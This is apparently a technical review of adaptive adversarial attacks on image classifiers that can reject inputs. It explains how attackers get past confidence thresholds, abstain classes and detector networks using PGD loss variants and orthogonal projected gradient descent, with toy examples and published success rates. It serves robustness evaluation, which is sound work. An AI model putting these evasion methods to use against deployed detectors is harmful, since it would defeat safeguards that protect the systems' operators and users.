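# Adaptive attacks on classifiers that can reject inputs: non-differentiable rejection and how attackers optimise around it

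## Classifiers that can refuse to answer, and what an attack on one must achieve

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Many defences train the classifier to label such inputs correctly anyway, but progress has been slow. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the best models trained this way struggled to exceed 67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

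Other defences let the classifier decline to answer when an input looks suspicious. Detecting that something is wrong with a picture seems easier than recovering its true label, and most of the field has treated it that way, as Tramèr (2021) observes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. An attacker must now make the classifier both mislabel the input and accept it, because a wrong label achieves nothing if the classifier withholds it.

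### The base classifier and the usual attack on it

Start with a classifier that always gives a label. Call it the base classifier, $h$. For an input $x$ the network computes a score $z_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into class probabilities. The predicted label is the most probable class:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}, \qquad h(x) = \arg\max_i \, p_i(x).$$

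The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie and the predicted label changes. The usual measure of how badly the network does on an input $x$ with true label $y$ is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$. This loss is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on $y$, and it grows without limit as $p_y(x)$ falls towards zero.

An attacker with no restrictions could swap the picture for a different one, so researchers set a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and allow only inputs $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$. We call this allowed region $B_\varepsilon(x)$. The most common norm for images is $\ell_\infty$, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical budget on CIFAR-10 is $8/255$, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

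The attacker now wants a point in $B_\varepsilon(x)$ where the loss is high. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method, repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker holds the network's weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient at each pixel gives the direction in which the loss rises, and the attacker moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the allowed region, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its clean value. (The method is called "descent" because climbing $L$ is the same as descending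 $-L$.) The attacker usually begins at a random point in $B_\varepsilon(x)$ and may repeat the run from several such points.

Experiments by Mądry and colleagues give some reason to trust PGD on ordinary classifiers. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. But Mądry and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of classifiers that always answer, and the loss values may not cluster in the same way when the objective also depends on the input being accepted.

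### Adding the option to refuse

A selective classifier $f$ combines the base classifier with a rule for refusing. Write $A(x) = 1$ when the rule accepts an input and $A(x) = 0$ when it rejects, and use the symbol $\bot$ for a rejection:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } A(x) = 1,\\ \bot & \text{if } A(x) = 0.\end{cases}$$

The idea of letting a classifier reject inputs is much older than adversarial examples. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) cite work by Chow and by Hellman from 1970 and give two reasons for rejecting an input. The classes may overlap in some region, so that no model could be reliable there, or the input may look unlike anything in the training data. Both problems can arise without an attacker, and a designer can then reasonably judge a rejection rule by its average performance. That average is much less informative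 when there is an attacker, who will choose an input on which the rule errs.

Four rejection rules are common. The simplest is a confidence threshold, which accepts an input if the largest class probability is at least $\tau$. A designer can instead add an "abstain" class to the $N$ real ones and train the network to assign suspicious inputs to it. Some defences train a separate detector that scores the input and accepts or rejects it depending on the score's sign. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains the classifier and such a rejection function jointly against attacks on both. The fourth rule rejects an input if the base classifier's prediction changes anywhere within a small distance of it, the rejection radius $r$. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule of this kind. This rule is by far the hardest of the four to attack with gradients because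 it requires a search around every input.

### What counts as an error

Accuracy under attack needs a new definition once the classifier can refuse. Tramèr gives the one that most later work has adopted. For a clean input $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the robust error with rejection is

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbf{1}\big\{\, f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\big\}\right],$$

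where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A test point therefore counts as an error in either of two cases. The selective classifier may mislabel or reject the clean input, or it may accept some allowed perturbation of that input with a wrong label. Robust accuracy with rejection is one minus this quantity.

Without the condition on clean inputs, a classifier that rejected everything would score perfectly. For perturbed inputs, the definition never penalises rejection, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object to this because rejecting a barely altered road sign has harmful consequences too.

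Suppose a selective classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, mislabels 40 and rejects 60. An evaluator attacks the 900 and, for 300 of them, finds a perturbed version that the classifier accepts and mislabels, so the measured robust accuracy with rejection is 60%. This is only an upper bound, because the definition takes a maximum over every point in $B_\varepsilon(x)$, which nobody can normally compute for a neural network, and the evaluator has used only the points the attack found. A weak attack can therefore make the classifier look more robust than it is. If a better attack breaks another 200 images, the measured accuracy drops to 40% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

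### The attacker's two conditions

If the selective classifier already mislabels or rejects the clean input, the attacker has nothing left to do. Otherwise he needs an $x'$ in $B_\varepsilon(x)$ with $f(x') \notin \{y,\bot\}$. Since $f(x')$ equals $h(x')$ whenever the rule accepts, this splits into two requirements that the same point must meet:

$$h(x') \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(x') = 1.$$

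He has to cross the decision boundary of the base classifier, and the rejection rule has to accept him where he lands.

Ordinary PGD tries to cause a wrong label but does not try to avoid rejection. This can mislead an attacker even when the classifier uses a simple confidence threshold, such as rejecting any image on which no class reaches $\tau = 0.9$. Suppose that on one perturbed image the true class has probability 0.01 and two wrong classes have 0.49 each. The cross-entropy is high, about 4.6, but the classifier rejects the image. On another perturbed image, the true class has 0.04 and a single wrong class has 0.95. The cross-entropy is only about 3.2, so an attacker who maximises it will prefer the first image, even though the classifier accepts the second with a wrong label.

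With the neighbourhood check, the two conditions can conflict. In a simple example, inputs are points on a line, a clean photograph of a cat is at 0, and the attacker has a budget of 1, so they can reach anything between −1 and 1. The base classifier answers "dog" from 0.5 to 0.7 and everywhere to the left of −0.6, and "cat" elsewhere. The rejection radius is 0.2, so the selective classifier rejects any point within 0.2 of a change of label. It accepts the clean photograph, whose nearest change of label is 0.5 away.

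Suppose the loss rises more steeply to the right of 0 than to the left. PGD started from the clean photograph steps right and settles at about 0.6, where the label is "dog". The interval labelled "dog" there is only 0.2 wide, so every point in it is within 0.1 of an edge, and the selective classifier rejects them all. A careless evaluator would record a success for the defence. But the photograph still counts as an error under the definition above, because the classifier accepts inputs between −1 and −0.8 and labels them "dog".

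An attacker who moves the input left from 0 takes it into the rejected band at −0.4, across the decision boundary at −0.6 and out of the band only after −0.8. While the input is still on the cat side, any term in the attacker's objective that rewards acceptance pushes it back towards 0, because the easiest way to be accepted is to become an obvious cat again. Past −0.6, the same term pushes it further left, as the attacker wants. The term therefore works against the attack only on the cat side, where every attack begins. A random start far enough to the left would solve the problem in this sketch, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values instead of one coordinate, so an evaluator has less reason to count on a lucky start.

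Attackers who look for the smallest change that flips the label do even worse against such a rule, because they stop just past the boundary, inside the band that the classifier rejects.

### Attackers who know about the rejection rule

An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and is restricted only by agreed limits such as the perturbation budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives essentially this definition. Full knowledge includes the network's weights and the rejection rule with its thresholds. This follows an old security principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

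An attacker who ignores the rejection rule finds points that fool the base classifier, but only by chance will the selective classifier accept them. Each rejected point counts in the defence's favour, even if another point in the same region would have been accepted with a wrong label. Kato and colleagues remark in passing that attacking only the classifier is weaker than attacking the classifier and rejection function together. Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how much weaker in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten detection methods.

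They took the ten methods from seven recent papers and tested them mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. In one round the attacker did not know a detector was present, and in another the attacker knew the detector and all its parameters. The attack set no advance limit on how much an image could change. It used gradient descent to search for a misclassified image as close as possible to the original, so its success rate means little without the distance between the two images. On MNIST, the mean Euclidean distance was 2.05 against an undefended network. The results for three of the detectors follow.

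| Detector (MNIST) | Detection rate, unaware attacker | Success rate, aware attacker | Mean distance, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The contrast is clearest in the first two rows, where both detectors look nearly perfect against the unaware attacker. The aware attacker beat them every time and had to change the image only slightly more than without a detector. The attack also worked without access to the parameters. When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half the training data to build a copy of the extra-class defence, images made against the copy fooled the real one 98% of the time.

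They found that none of the ten methods withstood an attacker who knew about it. By their count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Even without such an attacker, the extra-class and separate-detector methods reached a 70% detection rate on CIFAR-10 only by also flagging 40% of clean images. Under the error measure above, rejecting those clean images would limit robust accuracy with rejection to at most 60%, even with no attack.

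The dropout detector in the third row runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects the input if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner had beaten the separate detector by adding its score to the classifier as one more class and attacking the combination. They tried the same approach on dropout, with full knowledge of the defence, but it still caught 60% of their images because the uncertainty score varied over too wide a range for gradient descent to balance it against the other terms. They then removed the score from the objective, sampled a set of networks with the random choices fixed, and optimised for the same wrong label on all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though still imperceptible, and they considered this the only one of the ten defences not completely broken. The first attack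 was also adaptive, but an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a far stronger defence.

The field adopted part of this lesson. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues called tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". According to the paper, Carlini and Wagner regretted not making clear in 2017 that they had included the unaware attacker only to show how weak some defences were. They discouraged later papers from citing their study to justify assuming such an attacker. By 2020 nearly all new defences included some kind of adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen of these defences, several of which worked by detecting adversarial inputs, and circumvented all of them with existing tools.

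Many of the original evaluations reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Others used a loss function that tracked the attack's success poorly, as cross-entropy does in the threshold example above. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, an attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser, and more steps or restarts will not fix the problem.

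## When the rejection rule has a gradient: one objective for misclassification and acceptance

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector failed because gradient descent could not balance the detector's score against the rest of the objective. Rejection rules that are easy to differentiate can cause the same problem.

Suppose a classifier accepts an input when some differentiable score $g(x')$ is below zero, and rejects it otherwise. For a confidence threshold, $g(x') = \tau - \max_i p_i(x')$. The attacker's other condition fits the same form if we measure how far the true class is ahead of its best rival:

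$$m(x') = z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x').$$

The base classifier mislabels $x'$ when $m(x') < 0$. So the attacker needs a point in $B_\varepsilon(x)$ where $m$ and $g$ are both negative, and the usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the two:

$$J_\lambda(x') = m(x') + \lambda\, g(x'), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The second part is the rejection-avoidance term, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Many attacks use the negative cross-entropy, $-L$, instead of $m$.

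Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, regard this single objective as a step backwards. The earliest attacks on ordinary classifiers looked for the smallest change that caused a wrong label. Gradient descent can't handle "the label is wrong" as a constraint, so those attacks minimised the size of the change plus a weighted loss, and somebody had to tune the weight. PGD removed the need for a weight by making the loss the objective and the size of the change the constraint, which clipping can enforce. An attacker who must also avoid rejection can't do the same, because neural networks define both $m$ and $g$. Whichever one becomes the objective, the other remains as a constraint with no simple projection.

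### How a weighted sum fails

One term of the objective can dominate the other. With PGD's sign step, a term whose gradient is smaller in magnitude at every pixel has no influence on the attack, because the sum of two gradients has the sign of the larger one.

The balance also shifts during the search. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score is $p_y - 1$. On a clean image where the network gives the true class probability 0.999, this is −0.001. Once the attack has reduced $p_y$ to 0.01, it is −0.99, nearly a thousand times larger in magnitude. If the gradient of $g$ stays roughly the same size, a $\lambda$ small enough to let the attack start may be far too small by the end.

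Even when the gradients are of similar size, they may point in opposite directions. Take an input with two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, each of which the attacker can change by at most 1. The clean input is a cat at $(0,0)$, and

$$m = 0.55 - u, \qquad g = u - 0.5v - 0.2.$$

Raising $u$ moves the label from "cat" to "dog" but also makes the input more suspicious. Raising $v$ makes it less suspicious without changing the label. The classifier labels the input "dog" when $u > 0.55$, but even at the maximum $v = 1$, it accepts the input only when $u < 0.7$. The inputs that are both labelled "dog" and accepted form a small triangle with corners at $(0.55, 0.7)$, $(0.55, 1)$ and $(0.7, 1)$.

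Gradient descent on $J_\lambda$ moves in the direction $(1-\lambda,\ 0.5\lambda)$ until it meets the limits. It ends here:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Final point | $m$ | $g$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | −0.45 | 0.3 | dog, rejected |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0.55 | −0.7 | cat, accepted |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1.55 | −1.7 | cat, accepted |

No other weight does better, because a sum of two linear functions over a square has its minimum at a corner, and no corner lies in the triangle. Every $\lambda$ below 1 leads to the first outcome and every $\lambda$ above 1 to the third. At $\lambda = 1$ all points along the top edge tie, but a search that starts from the clean input stops at the cat. An evaluator who looked only at final points would conclude that the defence holds.

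Bryniarski and colleagues call this failure perturbation waste. An attack wastes its perturbation budget when it pushes one condition well past the required threshold while the other remains unmet. At $(1,1)$ the attack is 0.45 beyond the decision boundary, although any positive distance would be enough, and its movement in $u$ causes the rejection.

An attacker can partly fix this by testing every step of the search and keeping any success. This works for $\lambda$ between about 0.72 and 1, where the path to $(1,1)$ runs through the triangle. Real networks are also nonlinear, so the search may settle at a successful point for some weights. Bryniarski and colleagues acknowledge that a range of suitable weights exists if the search reaches the global minimum, but the attacker doesn't know the range in advance. The weight must also suit both the start and the end of the search, and in the worst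 case no constant weight does.

### Attacking an abstain class

An attacker does not need $\lambda$ when the network scores abstention as an extra class $a$ alongside the real classes. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained such networks in *Playing it Safe*. They needed good attacks for training as well as evaluation, because their method trains each network on inputs that an attack has just produced.

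Their first idea was to maximise the same loss that the training reduces, for example $-\log(p_y + p_a)$. This search often failed to converge. They blamed gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs still exist nearby but the gradient no longer leads to them. A loss built from the raw class scores worked better:

$$\ell_{\text{abstain}} = \max_{i \notin \{y, a\}} z_i - \max(z_y, z_a).$$

This combined loss is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than both the true class and abstention, meaning the input is misclassified and accepted. Each gradient step pushes down only the higher of the true-class and abstention scores.

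PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum, for instance where the abstain region lies between the true class and a wrong one. Laidlaw and Feizi dealt with this by changing the loss during the run. With $t$ for the current step and $T$ for the total, the interpolating loss is

$$\ell_{\text{interp}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{t}{T}\right)(-m) + \tfrac{t}{T}\,\ell_{\text{abstain}},$$

and the switching loss uses $-m$ for the first half of the steps and $\ell_{\text{abstain}}$ for the rest. In $m$ the abstain class counts as just another rival of $y$. The attack may therefore enter the abstain region freely at first, and only later does the loss push it out again, preferably on the far side.

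A long step can also jump over the region where a wrong class wins, which may be only a narrow gap between the true class's region and the abstain region. For training on CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi optimised the combined loss for ten steps of size $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon(0.8)^t$, so each step was a fifth shorter than the last. On MNIST they used steps of size $\varepsilon/(t+5)$ and continued until the loss changed by less than 0.1 between steps. In the final evaluation they could run 100 steps, and kept the step size constant at $2\varepsilon/100$.

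The combined loss tended to find adversarial inputs in the small gaps, while the interpolating loss tended to find them beyond the abstain region. A network trained against one of these attacks was usually weak against the other, so the CIFAR-10 experiments switched randomly between the two attacks during training.

They also tried subtracting the sum $z_y + z_a$ instead of the larger of the two scores. With the sum, a failed attack can have a higher loss than a successful one. If the best wrong class scores 3 and the true and abstain classes score 2 each, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is −1. If those scores are 1, 2 and −3 respectively, the classifier still gives the right label, but the loss is 2. The sum version was the weakest of the four PGD losses on all eight of their CIFAR-10 networks.

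For comparison, Laidlaw and Feizi adapted DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as straight near the current point and computes the smallest change that would cross one. The ordinary version may cross a boundary into a wrong class's side and still be in the abstain region. At each step, their variant, DeepFool-Abstain, solves a small constrained problem to find the smallest change that puts a wrong class ahead of both $y$ and $a$, according to the straight-line approximation. They trained the two networks with the same loss and weighting, and attacked with budgets of $8/255$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). The table gives the percentage of test images for which each attack found an accepted, mislabelled version.

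| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, combined loss | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| PGD, sum version | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| PGD, interpolating loss | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, switching loss | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| DeepFool-Abstain | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Any of the six | 12.1% | 6.4% |

The interpolating loss was the best of the six on this CIFAR-10 network but found no adversarial examples on MNIST. An evaluator who chose it based on the CIFAR-10 results would have reported a perfect MNIST defence. The figure in the last row is well above that of any single attack, so different attacks break different images. An evaluator should therefore count an image as broken if any attack succeeds. The constrained version of DeepFool, which seems more principled than the ordinary one, did slightly worse on every CIFAR-10 network.

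Attackers can put other defences into this form with Carlini and Wagner's method of adding the detector's score to the classifier as one more class. They then have to put that score on a scale comparable with the class scores, which brings back some of the difficulty of choosing $\lambda$.

### Attacking a threshold on the winning score

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) introduces a defence that feeds the network's internal representations of an input at three layers to separate support vector machines (SVMs), which score the input by its closeness to stored training examples. A fourth SVM combines their outputs into a final score $s_k$ for each class. The defence rejects the input if the highest score doesn't exceed a threshold $\theta$. It has no trained abstain class, but we can treat rejection as a class 0 with a constant score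 $s_0 = \theta$.

The defence-aware attack minimises

$$\Omega(x') = s_y(x') - \max_{j \notin \{0, y\}} s_j(x').$$

The objective leaves out the constant $\theta$, which has no gradient. Raising the best wrong class's score should help with both conditions, since a high enough score wins the label and clears the threshold. The maximum excludes class 0, so the objective does not reward the attacker for landing in the reject region. Sotgiu and colleagues show on a two-dimensional example that this steers the attack away from that region.

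Minimising the true class's score $s_y$ minus the best wrong class's score does not guarantee acceptance. Suppose the defence rejects inputs whose top score is below $\theta = 0.5$. A point where the true class scores 0 and the best wrong class 0.45 has an objective value of −0.45, while a point where they score 0.3 and 0.6 has a value of −0.3. The first has the lower value but is rejected, while the second is accepted and misclassified. Replacing $s_y$ with $\max(s_y, \theta)$, as in Laidlaw and Feizi's combined loss, corrects the order by changing the values to 0.05 and −0.1.

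The scores are also difficult to search over because they fall as an input moves away from the training examples and are nearly flat far from them. The attack's basic step is $\alpha\nabla\Omega$, without taking the sign of the gradient, so it shrinks to almost nothing where the gradient is small. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore try a range of step sizes at each update, doubling the initial one ten times to reach 1,024 times its size, and keep whichever point gives the lowest $\Omega$. They present this as a way to escape local minima, but the longer steps can also move the attack across flat regions where a fixed small step would stall.

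Sotgiu's thesis (2023), *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, compares this line search with standard PGD using a normalised step. The line search did better where the optimisation was harder, including against Deep Neural Rejection on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A normalised step doesn't shrink in flat regions, so the line search's advantage probably comes from more than its ability to cross them.

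With the threshold set to reject 10% of clean images, the defence withstood the attack at small Euclidean budgets but failed at larger ones. It did slightly better than an earlier version that used only the last layer. Since the objective can score rejected points above accepted ones, a better objective might break the defence at smaller budgets.

### Attacking a score trained to expose wrong labels

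The rejection rule in Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, puts the attacker's two goals in conflict by design. The most useful quantity for deciding whether to reject would be $p_y$, the probability that the network gives to the true class. The defence can't compute it when the classifier is in use, because it doesn't know $y$. So Pang and colleagues train a small auxiliary network $q(x)$, with values between 0 and 1, to correct the ordinary confidence:

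$$R(x) = q(x)\,\max_i p_i(x).$$

Training pushes this rectified confidence $R(x)$ towards $p_y(x)$, and the classifier accepts an input when $R(x)$ is high enough. The correction should be close to 1 when the input is classified correctly, and should lower the confidence to the true class's low probability when it is misclassified.

The simplest adaptive attack on this rule maximises cross-entropy plus a reward for rectified confidence:

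$$-\log p_y(x') + \eta \log R(x').$$

If $q$ were perfect, $R$ would equal $p_y$, and the expression would reduce to $-(1-\eta)\log p_y(x')$. For $\eta$ below 1, this is the ordinary attack with a smaller gradient and no adjustment for rejection. For $\eta$ above 1, it pushes $x'$ back toward the correct label, and at exactly 1 the gradient is zero. The attacker can succeed only where $q$ is wrong, so a weighted sum helps only to the extent that it finds such inputs.

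Pang and colleagues tried five objectives. One replaces the reward for $R$ with the loss used to train $q$, the binary cross-entropy between $R$ and $p_y$, so that the attack directly targets disagreement between them. However, increasing that loss raises $R$ only where $R$ already exceeds $p_y$, and elsewhere it lowers $R$ and makes rejection more likely. Two more objectives combine the same rejection terms with the network's confidence instead of the classification cross-entropy. The fifth, a multi-target version, aims at the wrong classes separately.

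They ran each attack on CIFAR-10 for 500 steps with ten restarts and a budget of $8/255$, and swept $\eta$ separately for each objective. One range went up to 1 and another up to 1,000, so a value of $\eta$ means little outside its own formula. They report that their rule outperformed the alternatives under these attacks. However, all five objectives are weighted sums and share the weaknesses of that form.

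In a second experiment, they set no limit on the size of the change and looked for the smallest one that fools the defence, as Carlini and Wagner had done in 2017. They added a term for $R$ to the attack objective and set the weight using nine rounds of binary search, with 1,000 steps in each round. The table gives the size of the change needed on CIFAR-10 to fool the classifier alone and to fool both the classifier and the rejection rule. SelectiveNet learns a selection score along with the classifier, and energy-based detection uses an estimate of how typical the input is.

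| Rejection rule | Largest pixel change (out of 255), classifier alone | Same, both | Squared Euclidean distance, classifier alone | Same, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 14.30 | 30.48 | 0.84 | 2.70 |
| Energy-based detection | 14.70 | 37.54 | 0.85 | 2.42 |
| Rectified confidence | 14.99 | 38.58 | 0.87 | 3.28 |

Avoiding rejection more than doubled the pixel change in every row. The three classifiers are about equally easy to fool without rejection, so the differences between the rows come mostly from the rejection rules. Rectified confidence is barely ahead of energy-based detection in pixel change, but its lead is clearer in Euclidean distance.

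These distances probably overstate the protection. The attack counted as a success only if the rejection score was above its median on the training set, a threshold that about half of the training images fail. A deployed classifier would need a more lenient threshold, and the attacker could then succeed with smaller changes. The search may also have missed smaller changes that work, since it too relies on a weighted sum.

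### Working on one condition at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues drop the sum. Their selective gradient descent looks at the current label before each step and uses only one of the two gradients:

$$d = \begin{cases} \nabla m(x') & \text{if } m(x') \geq 0,\\ \nabla g(x') & \text{if } m(x') < 0,\end{cases} \qquad x' \leftarrow \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}(x' - \alpha d).$$

While the label is correct, the attack optimises only for misclassification, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero before it crosses the decision boundary. Once the label is wrong, the attack optimises only for acceptance. It therefore never optimises for misclassification more than necessary, and the relative size of the two gradients doesn't matter because the attack never adds them.

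In the two-dimensional example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the first six steps take the attack to $(0.6, 0)$. The label there is "dog", but $g$ is 0.4 and the classifier rejects the input. The next step lowers $g$ by moving to $(0.5, 0.05)$, where the label is "cat" again, and the step after that moves to $(0.6, 0.05)$. Each such pair of steps leaves $u$ unchanged and increases $v$ by 0.05. The attack succeeds at $(0.6, 0.85)$ after 40 steps, whereas it failed with every constant weight.

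Much of that effort goes into undoing the previous step. Orthogonal projected gradient descent avoids this by removing from the chosen gradient its component along the other one:

$$d = \begin{cases} \nabla m - \dfrac{\nabla m \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if } m(x') \geq 0,\\[2ex] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla m}{\|\nabla m\|^2}\,\nabla m & \text{if } m(x') < 0.\end{cases}$$

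The remaining component is perpendicular to the other function's gradient, so a small step along it leaves that function almost unchanged. This description is a better guide for implementation than the formula Bryniarski and colleagues print, which reverses the subscripts of the projection and, on the usual reading, only rescales the chosen gradient. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which proposes training detectors on attacks against them, repeats the reversed formula.

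In the example, $\nabla m = (-1, 0)$ and $\nabla g = (1, -0.5)$. The component of $\nabla m$ along $\nabla g$ is $-0.8\,\nabla g$, and removing it gives

$$d = (-1, 0) + 0.8\,(1, -0.5) = (-0.2, -0.4).$$

Each step therefore adds 0.02 to $u$ and 0.04 to $v$, and $g$ stays at −0.2. After 25 steps the attack reaches $(0.5, 1)$, where $v$ is at its limit. Clipping then holds $v$ at 1, so $g$ rises, but only to −0.14 when the label changes three steps later at $(0.56, 1)$. The classifier would have accepted every point on this path.

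The attack stops if the two gradients are exactly opposed, because the subtraction leaves nothing, and its steps become very short if they are nearly opposed. The step is also no longer at a right angle if the attacker applies PGD's sign step to $d$. In the example, a sign step would raise $u$ and $v$ equally, and $g$ would increase.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the orthogonal attack on four published detectors that nobody had broken, and the selective attack on three of them. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the network that attract attacks, and rejects inputs whose internal activations resemble those patterns. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activations of the first. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector checks for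 unnatural differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique taken from methods for finding hidden messages in pictures.

Evaluators had trusted such detectors because they worked well against simple attacks. In tests of the honeypot defence on CIFAR-10, a one-step attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector told the attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly. The table gives the share of attacks that got an image classified with a randomly chosen wrong label and accepted by the detector, when the detector's threshold rejects 5% of clean images. The attack budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about $8/255$.

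| Detector | Originally reported | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.031 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 100% |

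At the larger budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded on every image, so accuracy under attack was zero for all four detectors. Even with thresholds set to reject half of all clean images, which is too many for practical use, the attack at this budget still succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time. The developers of the honeypot defence and of Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the adversarial images got past their detectors.

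Each version is better in some settings. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one. Against the honeypot defence with half of clean images rejected, the orthogonal attack had a success rate of 93%, compared with 50.5% for the selective attack. An evaluator therefore has good reason to run both, and Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the method to new defences without adapting it.

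The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from abandoning the weighted sum. Bryniarski and colleagues compared their results with the success rates that the defences' developers reported, and did not run a carefully tuned weighted sum against the same detectors, so some of the improvement may come from more careful attacking. The results do show that the four detectors were much weaker than their published evaluations suggested.

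Both methods need $\nabla g$, but the steganalysis detector has no usable gradient. It rounds pixel differences to whole numbers, counts how often each pair occurs, and passes the counts to an ensemble of classifiers that is also hard to differentiate. Bryniarski and colleagues had to build a differentiable approximation of the counts and train a small neural network to replace the ensemble before they could attack the detector.

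## Why acceptance has no usable gradient when rejection is itself a search

The steganalysis detector applies the same fixed calculation to every image, so Bryniarski and colleagues could replace its non-differentiable steps with smooth ones. Some defences instead search around each input and accept or reject it based on what they find. The network is differentiable, but the decision is binary, and changing the input also moves the region that the defence searches.

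### The neighbourhood rule

From here on, $z$ without a subscript is the input the attacker is trying out, $z'$ is a nearby point that the defence examines, and $x$ is still the clean input. In symbols, with $r$ for the rejection radius, the neighbourhood rule is

$$A(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(z') = h(z) \text{ for every } z' \in B_r(z),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule goes back to a theoretical construction of Tramèr's that would take far too long to run exactly.

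Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, the published version of their 2023 preprint, use PGD instead. Their defence takes the label that the network currently gives to $z$ and looks for the nearby point where the network supports that label least:

$$\max_{z' \in B_r(z)} L\big(z', h(z)\big).$$

It rejects $z$ if the label there is different. The check takes about as much computation as an ordinary PGD attack on each input. Their theory suggests a radius of $\varepsilon/3$, but most of their experiments use $\varepsilon/4$, which is $2/255$ for the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

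If PGD finds a different label, the exact rule would also reject $z$. If PGD finds none, it may have missed one, so the implemented defence may accept some inputs that the exact rule would reject.

Unless $z$ lies at exactly distance $r$ from the decision boundary, a small enough change to $z$ doesn't change $A$, so the gradient of $A$ is zero. At exactly distance $r$, $A$ jumps and has no gradient. Adding $A$ to the objective therefore doesn't help an attacker running PGD choose a direction.

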